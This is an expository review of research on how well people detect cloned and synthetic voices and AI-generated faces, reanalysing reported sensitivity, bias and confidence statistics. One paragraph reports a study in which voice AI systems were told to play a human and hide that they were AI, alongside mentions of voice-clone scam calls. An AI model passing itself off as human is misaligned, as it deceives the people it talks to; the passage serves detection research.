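People can often tell when software has invented a voice, but they struggle to tell when it has cloned a real person's voice. Lavan and colleagues tested both kinds in October 2024, using generic voices and clones made with ElevenLabs' tools. They expected the clones in particular to be hyperrealistic, because each one imitates a specific person.

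The researchers ran three experiments, each with 50 listeners who lived in the UK and spoke English as their first language. One used 40 recordings of real people and 40 generic voices. Another used the same recordings and 40 clones of those speakers. A third, mixed experiment used all 120 clips. Every clip was a single sentence. Except in the mixed experiment, listeners rated each voice for trustworthiness and dominance before learning that some voices were synthetic. All listeners then rated how real each voice sounded, and then labelled each one "human" or "AI-generated".

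| Experiment | Genuine called human | Synthetic called human | Reported d′ | d′ from the average rates | Reported c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic voices only | 81% | 41% | 1.30 | 1.11 | +0.38 |
| Clones only | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.29 |
| Mixed: clones | 72% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.06 | +0.65 |
| Mixed: generic voices | 72% | 39% | 2.93 | 0.86 | −0.51 |

The table reverses the sign of the paper's c, so a positive value still means a leaning towards "human".

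Listeners could tell the generic voices from the recordings, although they still judged 41% of the generic voices to be human. With clones, they did little better than chance: their d′ of 0.10 was not significantly different from zero and corresponds to 53% correct in a pair test. In the mixed experiment, the d′ for clones was just large enough to be significant, but it corresponds to only 54% correct. With 50 listeners, the margin of error on these averages is about ±0.1, so the true d′ for these clips is unlikely to be much above 0.2.

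Listeners did not trust a voice less when they recognised it as synthetic. Before they knew any of the voices were synthetic, they rated the generic voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 against 53.8 out of 100) and much more dominant (58.1 against 40.4). The Firefly faces showed the same mismatch between realism and trust.

### An error in the mixed experiment

The d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in the mixed experiment cannot be right. Listeners called 72% of the recordings and 39% of the generic voices human, which gives a d′ of 0.583 − (−0.279) = 0.86. A d′ calculated from average rates is usually somewhat too low, but not by this much. In the experiment with only generic voices, the same calculation gives 1.11, while the paper reports 1.30.

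The reported figures are also inconsistent with each other. The distance from the middle of the genuine hump to the threshold, c + d′/2, depends only on how often a listener calls genuine recordings human. The comparisons with clones and with generic voices used the same answers to the same 40 recordings, so the average distance should be the same in both. The clone figures give 0.65 + 0.065 = 0.72, and the generic figures give −0.51 + 1.465 = 0.96. If the generic figures were correct, a typical listener would have called about 2% of the generic voices human, not 39%.

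Lavan and colleagues also analysed the labels with a regression model that does not use d′, and found a slightly smaller gap between generic voices and recordings in the mixed experiment than in the earlier one. The true d′ is therefore probably about 1.

The reported c of −0.51 is unreliable for the same reason. The average rates give a c of +0.15, a slight bias towards "human". Lavan and colleagues interpret the reported value as showing that listeners had switched to a bias towards "AI-generated", and suggest that the generic voices stood out next to the more convincing clones.

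### How the other clips change the verdict on a recording

All three experiments used the same 40 human recordings, but listeners called them human 81% of the time when they were mixed with generic voices, 62% when mixed with clones and 72% when mixed with both. Each experiment had different participants, but a gap of 19 percentage points between two groups of 50 is too large to attribute to that. Listeners also rated the recordings as sounding less real among clones (57.6) than among generic voices (64.0).

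Lavan and colleagues suggest that recordings sound especially human next to obviously artificial voices, and that convincing clones make listeners doubt their own judgment. Signal detection theory cannot separate these explanations, because a listener who needs less evidence before answering "AI-generated" gives the same answers as one to whom every recording sounds a little more artificial.

Listeners may also have had a rough idea of how many clips ought to be human. They judged 61% of all clips human in the generic-voice experiment and 60% in both the clone and mixed experiments, even though two thirds of the clips in the mixed experiment were synthetic. If people label a fairly fixed share of clips "AI-generated", they will give most of those labels to generic voices that are obviously synthetic. When the synthetic voices are clones, which are less obvious, more of the labels will go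 to genuine recordings.

The reported c barely reflects this, at +0.38 for generic voices and +0.29 for clones. It is measured from the midpoint between the distributions for real and synthetic voices, which moves when the synthetic voices change. Measured from the middle of the real-voice distribution, the threshold fell from 1.03 to 0.34, so listeners needed much less evidence to reject a real person's voice.

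The mixed experiment makes the same point with a single group of people. Their threshold was 0.72 above the middle of the distribution for genuine recordings. That gives a strong bias towards answering "human" when calculated against the clones (c = +0.65), but a mild one against the generic voices (about +0.2, assuming a true d′ of about 1). Because measured bias depends on the set of clips, studies should always report the false alarm rate on the genuine recordings alongside c.

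Accent also affected listeners' answers, but it had no consistent effect on their ability to tell cloned voices from recordings. The British listeners were more likely to call a voice human if its accent was British rather than American, whether or not the voice was synthetic.

### Is it the same person, and is it a person at all?

In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. A magician had made the clone with ElevenLabs for a $150 fee. Such a call has to sound both human and like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two qualities separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*.

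The researchers used 220 American speakers, who had recorded themselves reading sentences and answering open questions. ElevenLabs' software cloned each speaker's voice from two of these recordings. In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row, with different words, and said whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that some clips were synthetic. When both clips were genuine recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not answering "same" by default.

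Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated, after hearing two labelled examples of each. They correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the recordings. The hit rate is therefore 60.8% and the false alarm rate 32.6%, which gives:

d′ = 0.274 − (−0.451) = 0.73

c = −½ (0.274 − 0.451) = +0.09

Listeners showed a real but modest ability to tell cloned voices from recordings, equivalent to about 70% correct in a pair test, and almost no bias. Their sensitivity was much higher than the d′ of 0.10 that Lavan and colleagues found for clones from the same company.

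Several differences between the studies could explain this. Lavan and colleagues cloned each voice from a longer sample and cleaned up every clip, while Barrington and colleagues left in the sounds of people talking at home. In the second study, all listeners correctly classified six of the clips. These were all real recordings, five of them unscripted, and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Barrington and colleagues generated their clones of unscripted answers from automatic transcripts, which may have left out such hesitations.

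Listeners also did better with longer clips and, according to the paper's text, with unscripted ones, though the regression table gives the opposite sign for scripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that mixed the two. Accuracy also rose weakly with length. But the differences between types of speech were not statistically significant, and longer clips tended to be less scripted. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. That is sensible advice, but the study did not test it, because listeners heard only recordings.

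Background noise was one of the cues listeners mentioned most, coming up 79 times across the two tests. But the average level of noise in a clip had no significant effect on how well they did. A scammer can easily add noise to a clone, and Barrington and colleagues recommend ignoring it.

### Sixteen scam calls

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, put synthetic voices into scam scripts and concluded that people do reliably worse than guessing. In this small study, 22 people in the United States judged 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Four scripts, including a bank warning and a lottery prize, each had a calm and an urgent version, read once by a person and once by a generic voice from the company Play.ht. The clips used only four voices, two human and two synthetic, all male and American.

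Participants got 6 of the 16 clips right on average, or 37.5%. Bhatti and colleagues report that d′ was approximately zero, without giving an exact figure, but an unbiased listener who got 37.5% right would have a d′ of 2 × z(37.5%), or −0.64. A negative d′ would mean that the group judged clones to be real more often than recordings, as people do with some synthetic faces.

Much of the discrepancy arises because the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong. Someone who answers "unsure" a quarter of the time and guesses the rest will score 37.5% on average, with a d′ of zero.

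The paper lists the most common answer to each clip and how many people gave it. These counts imply that between 38 and 73 of the 352 judgements (11% to 21%) were "unsure", fewer than the 88 needed to fully reconcile the two figures. When participants gave a definite answer, they were right between 42% and 47% of the time. For an unbiased listener, that corresponds to a d′ between about −0.4 and −0.1.

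So d′ was probably a little below zero, but the study cannot establish that people do worse than guessing. The researchers tested the score of 37.5% against 50%, but someone guessing would not be expected to score 50% when "unsure" is an allowed answer. The judgements were also not independent, since all 22 people heard the same four voices. One stilted human speaker alone could have lowered the overall result. Of the 22 people, 15 thought the urgent human reading of the bank script was AI-generated, and 16 thought the calm synthetic reading was human.

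Participants said they took filler words, pauses and stumbles as signs of a human speaker, and a monotone or very smooth delivery as a sign of AI. Bhatti and colleagues had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so these cues could not help listeners tell them apart. The fillers may be why their generic voices passed as human more easily than those of Lavan and colleagues, which read tidy sentences about rainbows. Some participants judged the situation instead of the voice, reasoning that a bank would use an automated system.

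### Why voices have not become hyperrealistic

Lavan and colleagues did not find hyperrealism in either kind of synthetic voice, and their experiments were large enough to detect an effect like the one for faces. In the clone experiment, the odds of listeners calling a clone human were 0.84 times the odds for a recording (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.13). The corresponding odds ratio for White StyleGAN2 faces in Miller and colleagues' repeat experiment was about 1.85.

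Lavan and colleagues compared each speaker's recording with its clone and found that some clones sounded more real than the recording and others much less real. However, each comparison used only one short sentence per voice.

They offer two possible explanations for the difference from faces. The first is that speech, unlike a photograph, unfolds over time, and people are well practised in following its rhythm and melody. This gives a synthetic voice more chances to sound wrong. The second is that people are worse at recognising individuals by voice than by face, so their sense of what a real voice sounds like may be too imprecise for a synthetic one to seem more real than a recording. These explanations are in tension, since the first relies on listeners being expert and the second on their being imprecise. Neither experiment tested them.

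How people interpret the cues may matter more. People misread facial cues such as good proportions, but the remaining differences between cloned and real voices seem to lead listeners toward the right answer. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three annotators compared genuine recordings with clones from Alibaba's speech model Qwen3-TTS and said that the clones kept a steadier pace. Two of them also found some clones emotionally flatter. Listeners in the scam-call study likewise associated monotone speech with AI. This association can lead people to mistake a dull human speaker for AI, but it does not make a steady clone sound more human than a real person.

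The contrast may also be due more to the software than to any difference between faces and voices. Not every face generator produces hyperrealism, and participants in Ivory and colleagues' study did better than chance with both faces and voices. Voice generators could start to produce hyperrealism as they improve, a possibility that Lavan and colleagues acknowledge with the "not (yet)" in their title.

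### Newer voices, live conversation, phone lines and people we know

The voices in the two main studies date from 2024, and both sets came from a commercial service. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 138 speech systems and found that commercial ones were among the hardest for listeners to detect. More recent work suggests that these systems can now sound human more easily than they can sound like a particular person.

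In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of clips to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The voices were those of 100 American public figures, and some clips were clones made with Cartesia's Sonic 3. Listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, 59% when one clip was a clone, and 26% when the clips were genuine recordings of two different people of similar background.

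The clones were less convincing than real recordings, but only by ten points. A person who hung up whenever a voice sounded slightly wrong would also hang up on many genuine callers. Barrington and colleagues' listeners were far better at matching genuine clips, probably because each speaker had recorded all the clips in the same way. Tang and Groh, who did not ask whether the voices were real or synthetic, took their clips from different interviews and podcasts, which is closer to comparing a phone call with a remembered voice.

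AI speech is harder to pass off as human in a conversation than in a single sentence. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 volunteers talking to nine AI systems that respond in speech, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told some of the systems to play a human role and hide that they were AI. Then 397 people made 2,968 judgements about whether the other speaker was human. They judged the speaker to be human in 7% to 31% of the AI dialogues, depending on the system, compared with 87% of human dialogues in English and 70% in Chinese. Even comparing the most convincing system (31%) with the Chinese human dialogues (70%) gives a d′ of about 1.0.

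The systems' words made sense, but their rhythm was too regular, they rarely hesitated and they expressed little emotion. The researchers had also evened out the pauses between turns, removing delays that might reveal a machine on a real call. But the judges listened to finished recordings at leisure, with nothing at stake. The systems dated from 2025, and such products improve quickly. A criminal can also avoid these conversational flaws by playing a prepared message, as the Biden caller did.

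Phone lines remove some of the acoustic cues that could reveal a cloned voice. Lavan et al. and Barrington et al. played listeners clearer audio than an ordinary call carries, and the best measurements of compression's effect come from software detectors. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a detector on 36 acoustic features of clean speech. Its equal error rate, the point at which it misses synthetic clips as often as it wrongly flags genuine ones, rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on compressed audio. This is roughly equivalent to a fall in d′ from 2.6 to 1.4.

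Human listeners use different cues and may not lose the same amount, but breaths and faint mouth noises are unlikely to survive a poor connection. Clones may even have an advantage on such a connection, since people understand cloned speech better than human speech in noisy surroundings, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026).

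Most of these listeners were judging strangers, or public figures they often failed to name. A parent who hears a clone of their child has much more to compare it with. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, then had 47 of them rate both versions of their own and their friend's voices. These listeners rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about equal, but 47 strangers tended to rate the same clones higher than the recordings.

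Knowing the speaker evidently helps people notice a clone's flaws. But the participants rated their impressions of each voice and did not try to detect fakes, and they gave more favourable ratings to clones they thought sounded more like the real speaker. Familiarity may therefore make people respond better to a clone of a friend if it is accurate enough.

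## Who is better at it, and does skill with faces carry over to voices?

Some people are consistently better than others at spotting synthetic faces. Chow and colleagues note that individual d′ scores in Miller and colleagues' experiment ran from about −2 to about +2. If everyone had been guessing on 50 synthetic and 50 genuine faces, nearly all scores would have fallen between −0.5 and +0.5, so most of the spread reflects real differences between people.

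Researchers disagree about why some people are better at detecting synthetic faces. Chow and colleagues credit a general ability to tell similar objects apart, while Dunn and colleagues credit expertise with faces. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect skill with faces to carry over to voices, and the first experiment to test the same people on both found only a weak link.

### The AI Face Test

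Chow and colleagues designed the AI Face Test to compare people rather than generators. Its first version shows 75 pairs, each with a StyleGAN face and a photograph of a real one, nearly all for a second and a half. Participants get feedback only on three practice pairs, because feedback throughout would turn the test into a measure of how fast they learn.

In the first study, the ability was stable, at least over a week. The study used the scores of 250 adults aged 18 to 45 in the United States, and 100 of them took the test again a week later. The correlation between their two scores, called the test–retest reliability, was 0.70. It would be 1 if everyone kept exactly the same rank. Part of the shortfall comes from luck on individual pairs, and correcting for that raises the correlation to 0.88.

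The time limit makes the test harder but doesn't seem to change what it measures. In a shortened version with 60 pairs, participants got 64.6% right on average (d′ = 0.53). Another 51 people took that version without a time limit and got 73% right (d′ = 0.87). The pairs that were hard for one group were also hard for the other (a correlation of 0.91).

### Object recognition, face recognition and intelligence

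The same 250 people also took two tests of face recognition and two of object recognition. In one test of each kind, they memorised several examples and later picked them out from similar ones. In the other, they briefly saw a single example and had to find it among three. The objects were invented shapes called Ziggerins and Greebles, which nobody had practised recognising. Chow and colleagues use the term "general object recognition" for the skill that such tests share. Earlier studies had linked it to success at finding lung nodules in chest X-rays and reading musical notation.

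Scores on the AI Face Test correlated about equally with object recognition (0.22) and face recognition (0.20). The correlation with AI experience, which participants reported in a seven-question survey, was −0.03.

Chow and colleagues then used latent-variable modelling. Because no single test measures an ability directly, the method estimates each ability from what several tests have in common, leaving out the errors and quirks of each test. It then estimates how strongly the abilities are related.

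Once they did this, only object recognition predicted the score. Its standardised effect was 0.49 in a model that treated the two abilities as separate but correlated, and 0.37 in one that treated face recognition as a branch of object recognition. An effect of 0.49 means a person one standard deviation better at recognising objects is about half a standard deviation better at spotting synthetic faces. In a second study with 250 new people, the effect was 0.43, and intelligence, measured with vocabulary, grammar and paper-folding puzzles, added nothing to the prediction. The researchers had to change their planned model for that study because it gave impossible results, such as negative variances.

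A rough calculation shows how a tie became a clear win. Random error weakens any correlation, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The two object tests agreed with each other only modestly (0.29), which implies a reliability of about 0.45 for their average. The face tests agreed better (0.54), for a reliability of about 0.70, and the AI Face Test's is 0.80. The correction therefore raises the correlation for objects more than the one for faces. It also raises the correlation between the two abilities from 0.42 to about 0.75, so they overlap heavily. The contribution of object recognition with face recognition held constant is then:

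(0.37 − 0.27 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.38

| Ability | Correlation with the AI Face Test | After correction | Contribution with the other held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Face recognition | 0.20 | 0.27 | −0.02 |

The result depends on how noisy the object tests are. If their reliability were 0.60 instead of 0.45, object recognition would contribute about 0.25 and face recognition about 0.11. The object tests differed in both the task and the kind of object, and Chow and colleagues argue that low agreement between them is to be expected if the ability is broad. That is reasonable, but the claim that face recognition adds nothing is much less secure than the claim that object recognition helps.

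Chow and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o rate how strongly features such as skin, lighting and hair pointed to the right answer. Good object recognisers tended to have the largest advantage on pairs where the genuine face's skin, lighting and hair offered few clues. The researchers conclude that these people see more precisely under difficult conditions and are not simply better at finding artefacts.

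### What super-recognisers notice

Dunn and colleagues compared 36 super-recognisers, who score near the top on standard face recognition tests, with 89 motivated controls whose face recognition was above average but not exceptional. Everyone judged 200 White faces one at a time, half of them synthetic (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). The super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the controls 50.7%.

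The super-recognisers' accuracy of 57.3% corresponds to a d′ of only 0.37 for someone with no bias. They outscored the controls by 0.55 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen super-recogniser would score higher than a randomly chosen control about 65% of the time. They also outscored a more typical sample by 15 points, so that sample scored about 42%, close to the 42.6% in Miller and colleagues' experiment. Most of that 15-point gap is therefore between the typical sample and the motivated controls. Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers also did better than controls, on newer StyleGAN3 faces. However, an earlier study that Gray and colleagues cite found no such advantage with deepfake videos.

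The more original finding is that super-recognisers tended to call a face synthetic if it lay near the centre of face-space, and the controls did not. This judgement was correct more often than not, because the synthetic faces clustered there. Dolan reports that the controls relied on age, tending to assume that older-looking faces were real.

People who were more sensitive to this excessive averageness were also better at telling synthetic faces from real ones. Dunn and colleagues present this sensitivity as the first mechanism linking expertise with faces to the detection of synthetic ones. If they are right, super-recognisers detect synthetic faces by the same typicality that Miller and colleagues thought made those faces convincing to everyone else.

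### Face expertise or general vision?

Both studies found that people who recognise faces well are somewhat better at spotting synthetic ones. Their findings differ on whether face recognition ability itself explains this advantage. Comparing super-recognisers with controls can't settle the question, because people chosen for exceptional face recognition will usually be good at recognising objects too.

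In Chow and colleagues' model that treats face and object recognition as separate abilities, the correlation between them is 0.81. Someone two standard deviations above average at recognising faces would be about 1.6 above average at recognising objects. Given the estimated effect of object recognition on detection, 0.37 to 0.49, that person should be 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations above average at spotting synthetic faces. Dunn and colleagues' super-recognisers were 0.55 standard deviations above controls who were themselves better than average, so general object recognition could account for most or all of their advantage.

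The averageness result is harder to explain that way. To notice that a face is suspiciously typical, a person needs a good sense of what typical faces look like, which is knowledge about faces. Chow and colleagues did not include averageness in their analysis of cues, so it's unclear whether people with strong object recognition use it too.

Ivory and Nightingale doubt that averageness is the cue, since they found no link between how average a face's shape was and how often people classified it correctly. They suggest that super-recognisers may respond to something else and mistake it for averageness. But their data came from ordinary participants, and Dunn and colleagues' controls showed no link either. The two teams also measured averageness differently, one from points on the face and the other with neural networks.

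The account based on general vision is better supported than the other as a prediction of who will do well, mainly because Chow and colleagues measured both abilities in the same people. A useful test would be to recruit people with prosopagnosia (face blindness) whose object recognition is intact. If they did as well as others with similar object recognition, face expertise could not be essential. Dunn told Dolan that some of the best participants in the study were not super-recognisers, and that even people with prosopagnosia might be good at spotting synthetic faces.

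Both accounts leave most of the skill unexplained. Object recognition explained between 14% and 23% of the differences in scores on Chow and colleagues' test, even after they removed measurement error. Dunn suspects that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" with a distinct talent (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*).

### From faces to voices

Earlier research had found that people who are very good at recognising faces also tend to be good at recognising voices, so Ivory and colleagues had reason to expect that skill at detecting synthetic faces might carry over to voices. They tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on both faces and voices. Each participant saw 20 synthetic and 20 genuine faces for 2.75 seconds each, and heard 20 voice clones and 20 genuine recordings once each. The voices came from Lavan and colleagues' collection, and nobody heard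 both a speaker and that speaker's clone.

The average d′ was 0.85 for faces and 0.20 for voices, or 65% and 54% correct. About 13% of participants scored at or below chance on the faces, compared with 35% on the voices.

The correlation between the two d′ scores was about 0.15 (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.29). It narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and Ivory and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence of a general ability to detect synthetic material. The correlation between people's response biases on the two tasks was about 0.17, but it reached significance (p = 0.030), and the researchers report it as a weak relationship. The two correlations are practically the same size and should be interpreted the same way. Confidence on the two tasks was far more strongly correlated, at about 0.8.

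Ivory and colleagues don't think the low voice scores hide a shared ability to detect synthetic faces and voices. They argue that such an ability would produce a correlation between the two scores even if one task were harder, and that the voice task can't have been impossible because some people did well on it.

Luck affects these scores more than the researchers allow. People who guess on 20 real and 20 synthetic clips will average a d′ of 0, but any one person's score will typically be off by about 0.4. Among 172 guessers, the highest score would probably be about 1. The actual voice scores had a standard deviation of 0.45, only slightly more than guessing would produce. By this estimate, luck accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the voice scores and about 40% in the face scores, which gives reliabilities of about 0.25 and 0.6.

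Two scores this noisy could not correlate highly even if they measured exactly the same skill. The highest correlation one would expect is √(0.25 × 0.6), or 0.39. The observed correlation of 0.15 is about two fifths of that, so the underlying skills could correlate at about 0.4. With 172 people, the data fit anything from no relationship to a correlation of about 0.75, and uncertainty in the reliability estimates widens that range further.

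The experiment suggests that the two skills are not identical, and it shows that a short test with faces is nearly useless for predicting how well someone will detect good voice clones. Ivory and colleagues recommend that police and courts not treat expertise in one medium as evidence of expertise in the other, which is sensible whatever the true correlation. The experiment cannot rule out a shared ability, but a stronger correlation would not have proved one either, since people who concentrate harder would do better at both tasks.

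A longer voice test would help, but it would need about 480 of these clips per person to reach a reliability of 0.80. Using clones that are easier to detect would be more practical. Chow and colleagues took this approach with faces by using an early generator.

Participants who reported paying more attention to smooth skin classified faces more accurately, and those who reported listening for breaths did slightly better with voices. Neither habit helps with the other task, so it would not be surprising if the two skills were partly separate.

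### Age, language and technical experience

Age makes a large difference, at least with some faces. In Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 adults judged 20 portraits each. The researchers had made the synthetic ones from real photographs in July 2025, using GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, later calculated d′ for almost the same participants.

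| Age | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 65.9% | 0.87 |

Older participants were worse at telling real from synthetic, but they were neither more trusting nor more suspicious, as the average c was close to 0 in every age group. The decline hardly begins before 40, which may be why Chow and colleagues found no effect of age among people aged 18 to 45. It was steeper on phones, where accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age, compared with 0.23 on computers. Older people may find details harder to see on small screens, but participants chose their own device and few of the older ones used a computer.

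Experience with AI predicts accuracy less consistently. Kim and Kim found a correlation of 0.25 between accuracy and how often phone users said they encountered AI, whereas Chow and colleagues found none. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* quotes Gauthier as saying that even "technology training" did not help, but the study measured self-reported familiarity with AI, not the effect of training.

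The difference may come from the generators. Kim and Kim's participants often mentioned texture and a painting-like look, and those who did were more accurate, so having seen many such pictures would help. Chow and colleagues' StyleGAN faces look different. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, examined 100 images from each of five generators and found overly smooth skin in more than half of those from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, but in none of those from StyleGAN2. When they tested 524 people, accuracy depended strongly on the generator, and images from newer generators were not always harder to detect. Someone who has learned to recognize one generator's images may have no advantage with another's.

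*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites one study in which listeners were better at detecting voice clones that spoke their native language, and performance declined with age. Three studies found that an education in computing made no difference. The native-language advantage is plausible because native speakers know their language's rhythm best, but familiarity can also affect bias, as accents did with Lavan and colleagues' British listeners.

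## Do people know when they are wrong?

In several of these experiments, participants also said how sure they were of their answers. Researchers and journalists often conclude that people are overconfident, which can mean that they overrate their ability, that they feel as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, or that the worst judges are the most confident.

People can be overconfident and still be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a participant who is 99% confident in every wrong answer. If the same person is 100% confident in every right answer, their confidence is far too high, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure is well calibrated, meaning their confidence is accurate on average, but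 it doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt.

### Do people rate their ability too highly?

Miller and colleagues' participants rated their confidence after every face, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("completely"). Their ratings averaged 64.8 for synthetic faces and 64.6 for photographs, but they correctly identified only 34% of the synthetic faces and 51% of the photographs. A rating of 65 could mean a 65% chance of being right, or about 82% if 0 stands for a pure guess. Either way, confidence was well above accuracy.

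*Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) found the same for two collections of deepfake videos. Participants gave only one rating per collection, so the result is about how they judged themselves overall, not how confident they were in each answer.

In Chen and Goh (2026), *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, 195 people aged 21 to 40 each judged two genuine and two synthetic videos of public figures. They correctly identified 79% of the genuine videos and 72% of the synthetic ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. Their confidence averaged 3.57 out of 5 for the genuine videos and 3.56 for the synthetic ones.

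Chen and Goh also calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On this measure, where zero is perfect, the average participant's error was 0.32 for synthetic videos and 0.24 for genuine ones. The researchers conclude that people are worse calibrated on synthetic videos.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because each participant's calibration error was calculated from only two videos of each kind. Someone who is 75% sure of both answers and has a 75% chance of being right each time is perfectly calibrated. But they can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so their calibration error will average 0.28. When Chen and Goh pooled all 390 judgements of each kind, the errors were 0.14 for synthetic videos and 0.13 for genuine ones. Pooling can hide errors, since one person's overconfidence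 may cancel another's underconfidence. The more reliable finding is that people were equally confident about both kinds of video but were right less often about the synthetic ones.

Whether Chen and Goh's participants were overconfident depends on how their ratings are converted to probabilities. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people, treated the lowest of five ratings as 50% confidence, because a guesser is right half the time, and the highest as 100%. On that scale, Chen and Goh's participants were about 82% sure, which was slightly too confident for genuine videos and ten points too confident for synthetic ones. If the ratings are instead divided by five, they were 71% sure, which was too low for genuine videos and about right for synthetic ones.

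### Measuring insight with meta-d′

Meta-d′ measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It avoids the problem of translating ratings into probabilities because giving high ratings to everything doesn't raise the score. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) treats confidence as a second detection task, in which people try to detect their own correct answers.

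The model uses the same two distributions of evidence as before, with the usual threshold between "genuine" and "synthetic", and adds a confidence threshold on each side of it. People are confident when the evidence falls beyond either outer threshold and unsure when it falls between them.

Suppose an unbiased person has a d′ of 1.10 and is confident when the evidence is at least one standard deviation from the main threshold. About 71% of synthetic items lie above the main threshold and 33% lie above the upper confidence threshold, so the person is confident in 46% of their correct "synthetic" answers. For genuine items, the figures are 29% and 6%, so the person is confident in 21% of their wrong "synthetic" answers. The percentages for "genuine" answers are the same by symmetry.

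To find meta-d′, researchers run this calculation backwards. They start with how often a participant was confident when right and when wrong, and find the d′ that would produce those rates in an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind their answers. Suppose another participant also has a d′ of 1.10 but is confident in 40% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d′ of only about 0.42 to produce those rates, so that is the participant's meta-d′. Equal percentages would give a meta-d′ of 0, and more confidence in wrong answers would give a negative one. With a finer rating scale, the model has more confidence thresholds, and a program finds the best fit to all of them at once.

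For an ideal observer, meta-d′ equals d′, so a low meta-d′ can reflect a low d′. Someone who barely perceives a difference between the two kinds of item gets many answers right by luck and cannot tell which ones. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, therefore recommends comparing the two measures by subtraction or division. Meta-d′ divided by d′ is called metacognitive efficiency. It is 1 for an ideal observer and about 0.4 for the second participant above, who makes poor use of the evidence when judging confidence.

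### Confident mistakes about White faces

Miller and colleagues expected people who were poor at detecting synthetic faces to be less confident, as earlier research on recognising people had found. Instead, participants who made more errors on synthetic faces were more confident (correlation 0.385). For photographs, those who made more errors were less confident (−0.235).

Meta-d′ was negative for 59% of participants, meaning that they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. People with a lower d′ also had a lower meta-d′ (a correlation of 0.479). The researchers divided participants into four groups:

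| | Meta-d′ below 0 | Meta-d′ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| d′ below 0 | 51% | 23% |
| d′ above 0 | 8% | 18% |

Miller and colleagues conclude that the poorest performers were the least aware of their errors. They call this a Dunning–Kruger effect, after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who found that people with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their ability. On this reading, half the participants had two separate failings, poor detection and poor awareness of their own errors.

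But signal detection theory predicts the second failing from the first. Suppose someone misreads good proportions as a sign of a real person, as Miller and colleagues' participants tended to do. The better proportioned a synthetic face is, the surer this person will be that it is real. If their d′ is −1.10, they will be confident in 46% of their wrong answers and 21% of their right ones, the reverse of the example above. Their meta-d′ will also be −1.10, giving an efficiency of 1, the score of an ideal observer. Their confidence follows the evidence as closely as possible, even though they misinterpret it.

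The table fits this explanation. Among participants with a negative d′, 51 of 74 (69%) also had a negative meta-d′, and among those with a positive d′, 18 of 26 (69%) had a positive meta-d′. Confidence agreed with the direction of people's judgements equally often in both groups, so the table shows no evidence that poor detectors monitored themselves less well than good ones.

Chance also accounts for many of the negative values. If nobody's confidence were related to their accuracy, about half of the participants would still have a negative meta-d′. In fact, 73 of the 124 participants (59%) did, and chance alone would produce a majority at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

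Miller and colleagues do not report metacognitive efficiency in the article or its supplement. They write in the supplement that meta-d′ already accounts for how well a person does the task. However, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) explains that meta-d′ depends strongly on task performance, which is why researchers compare it with d′.

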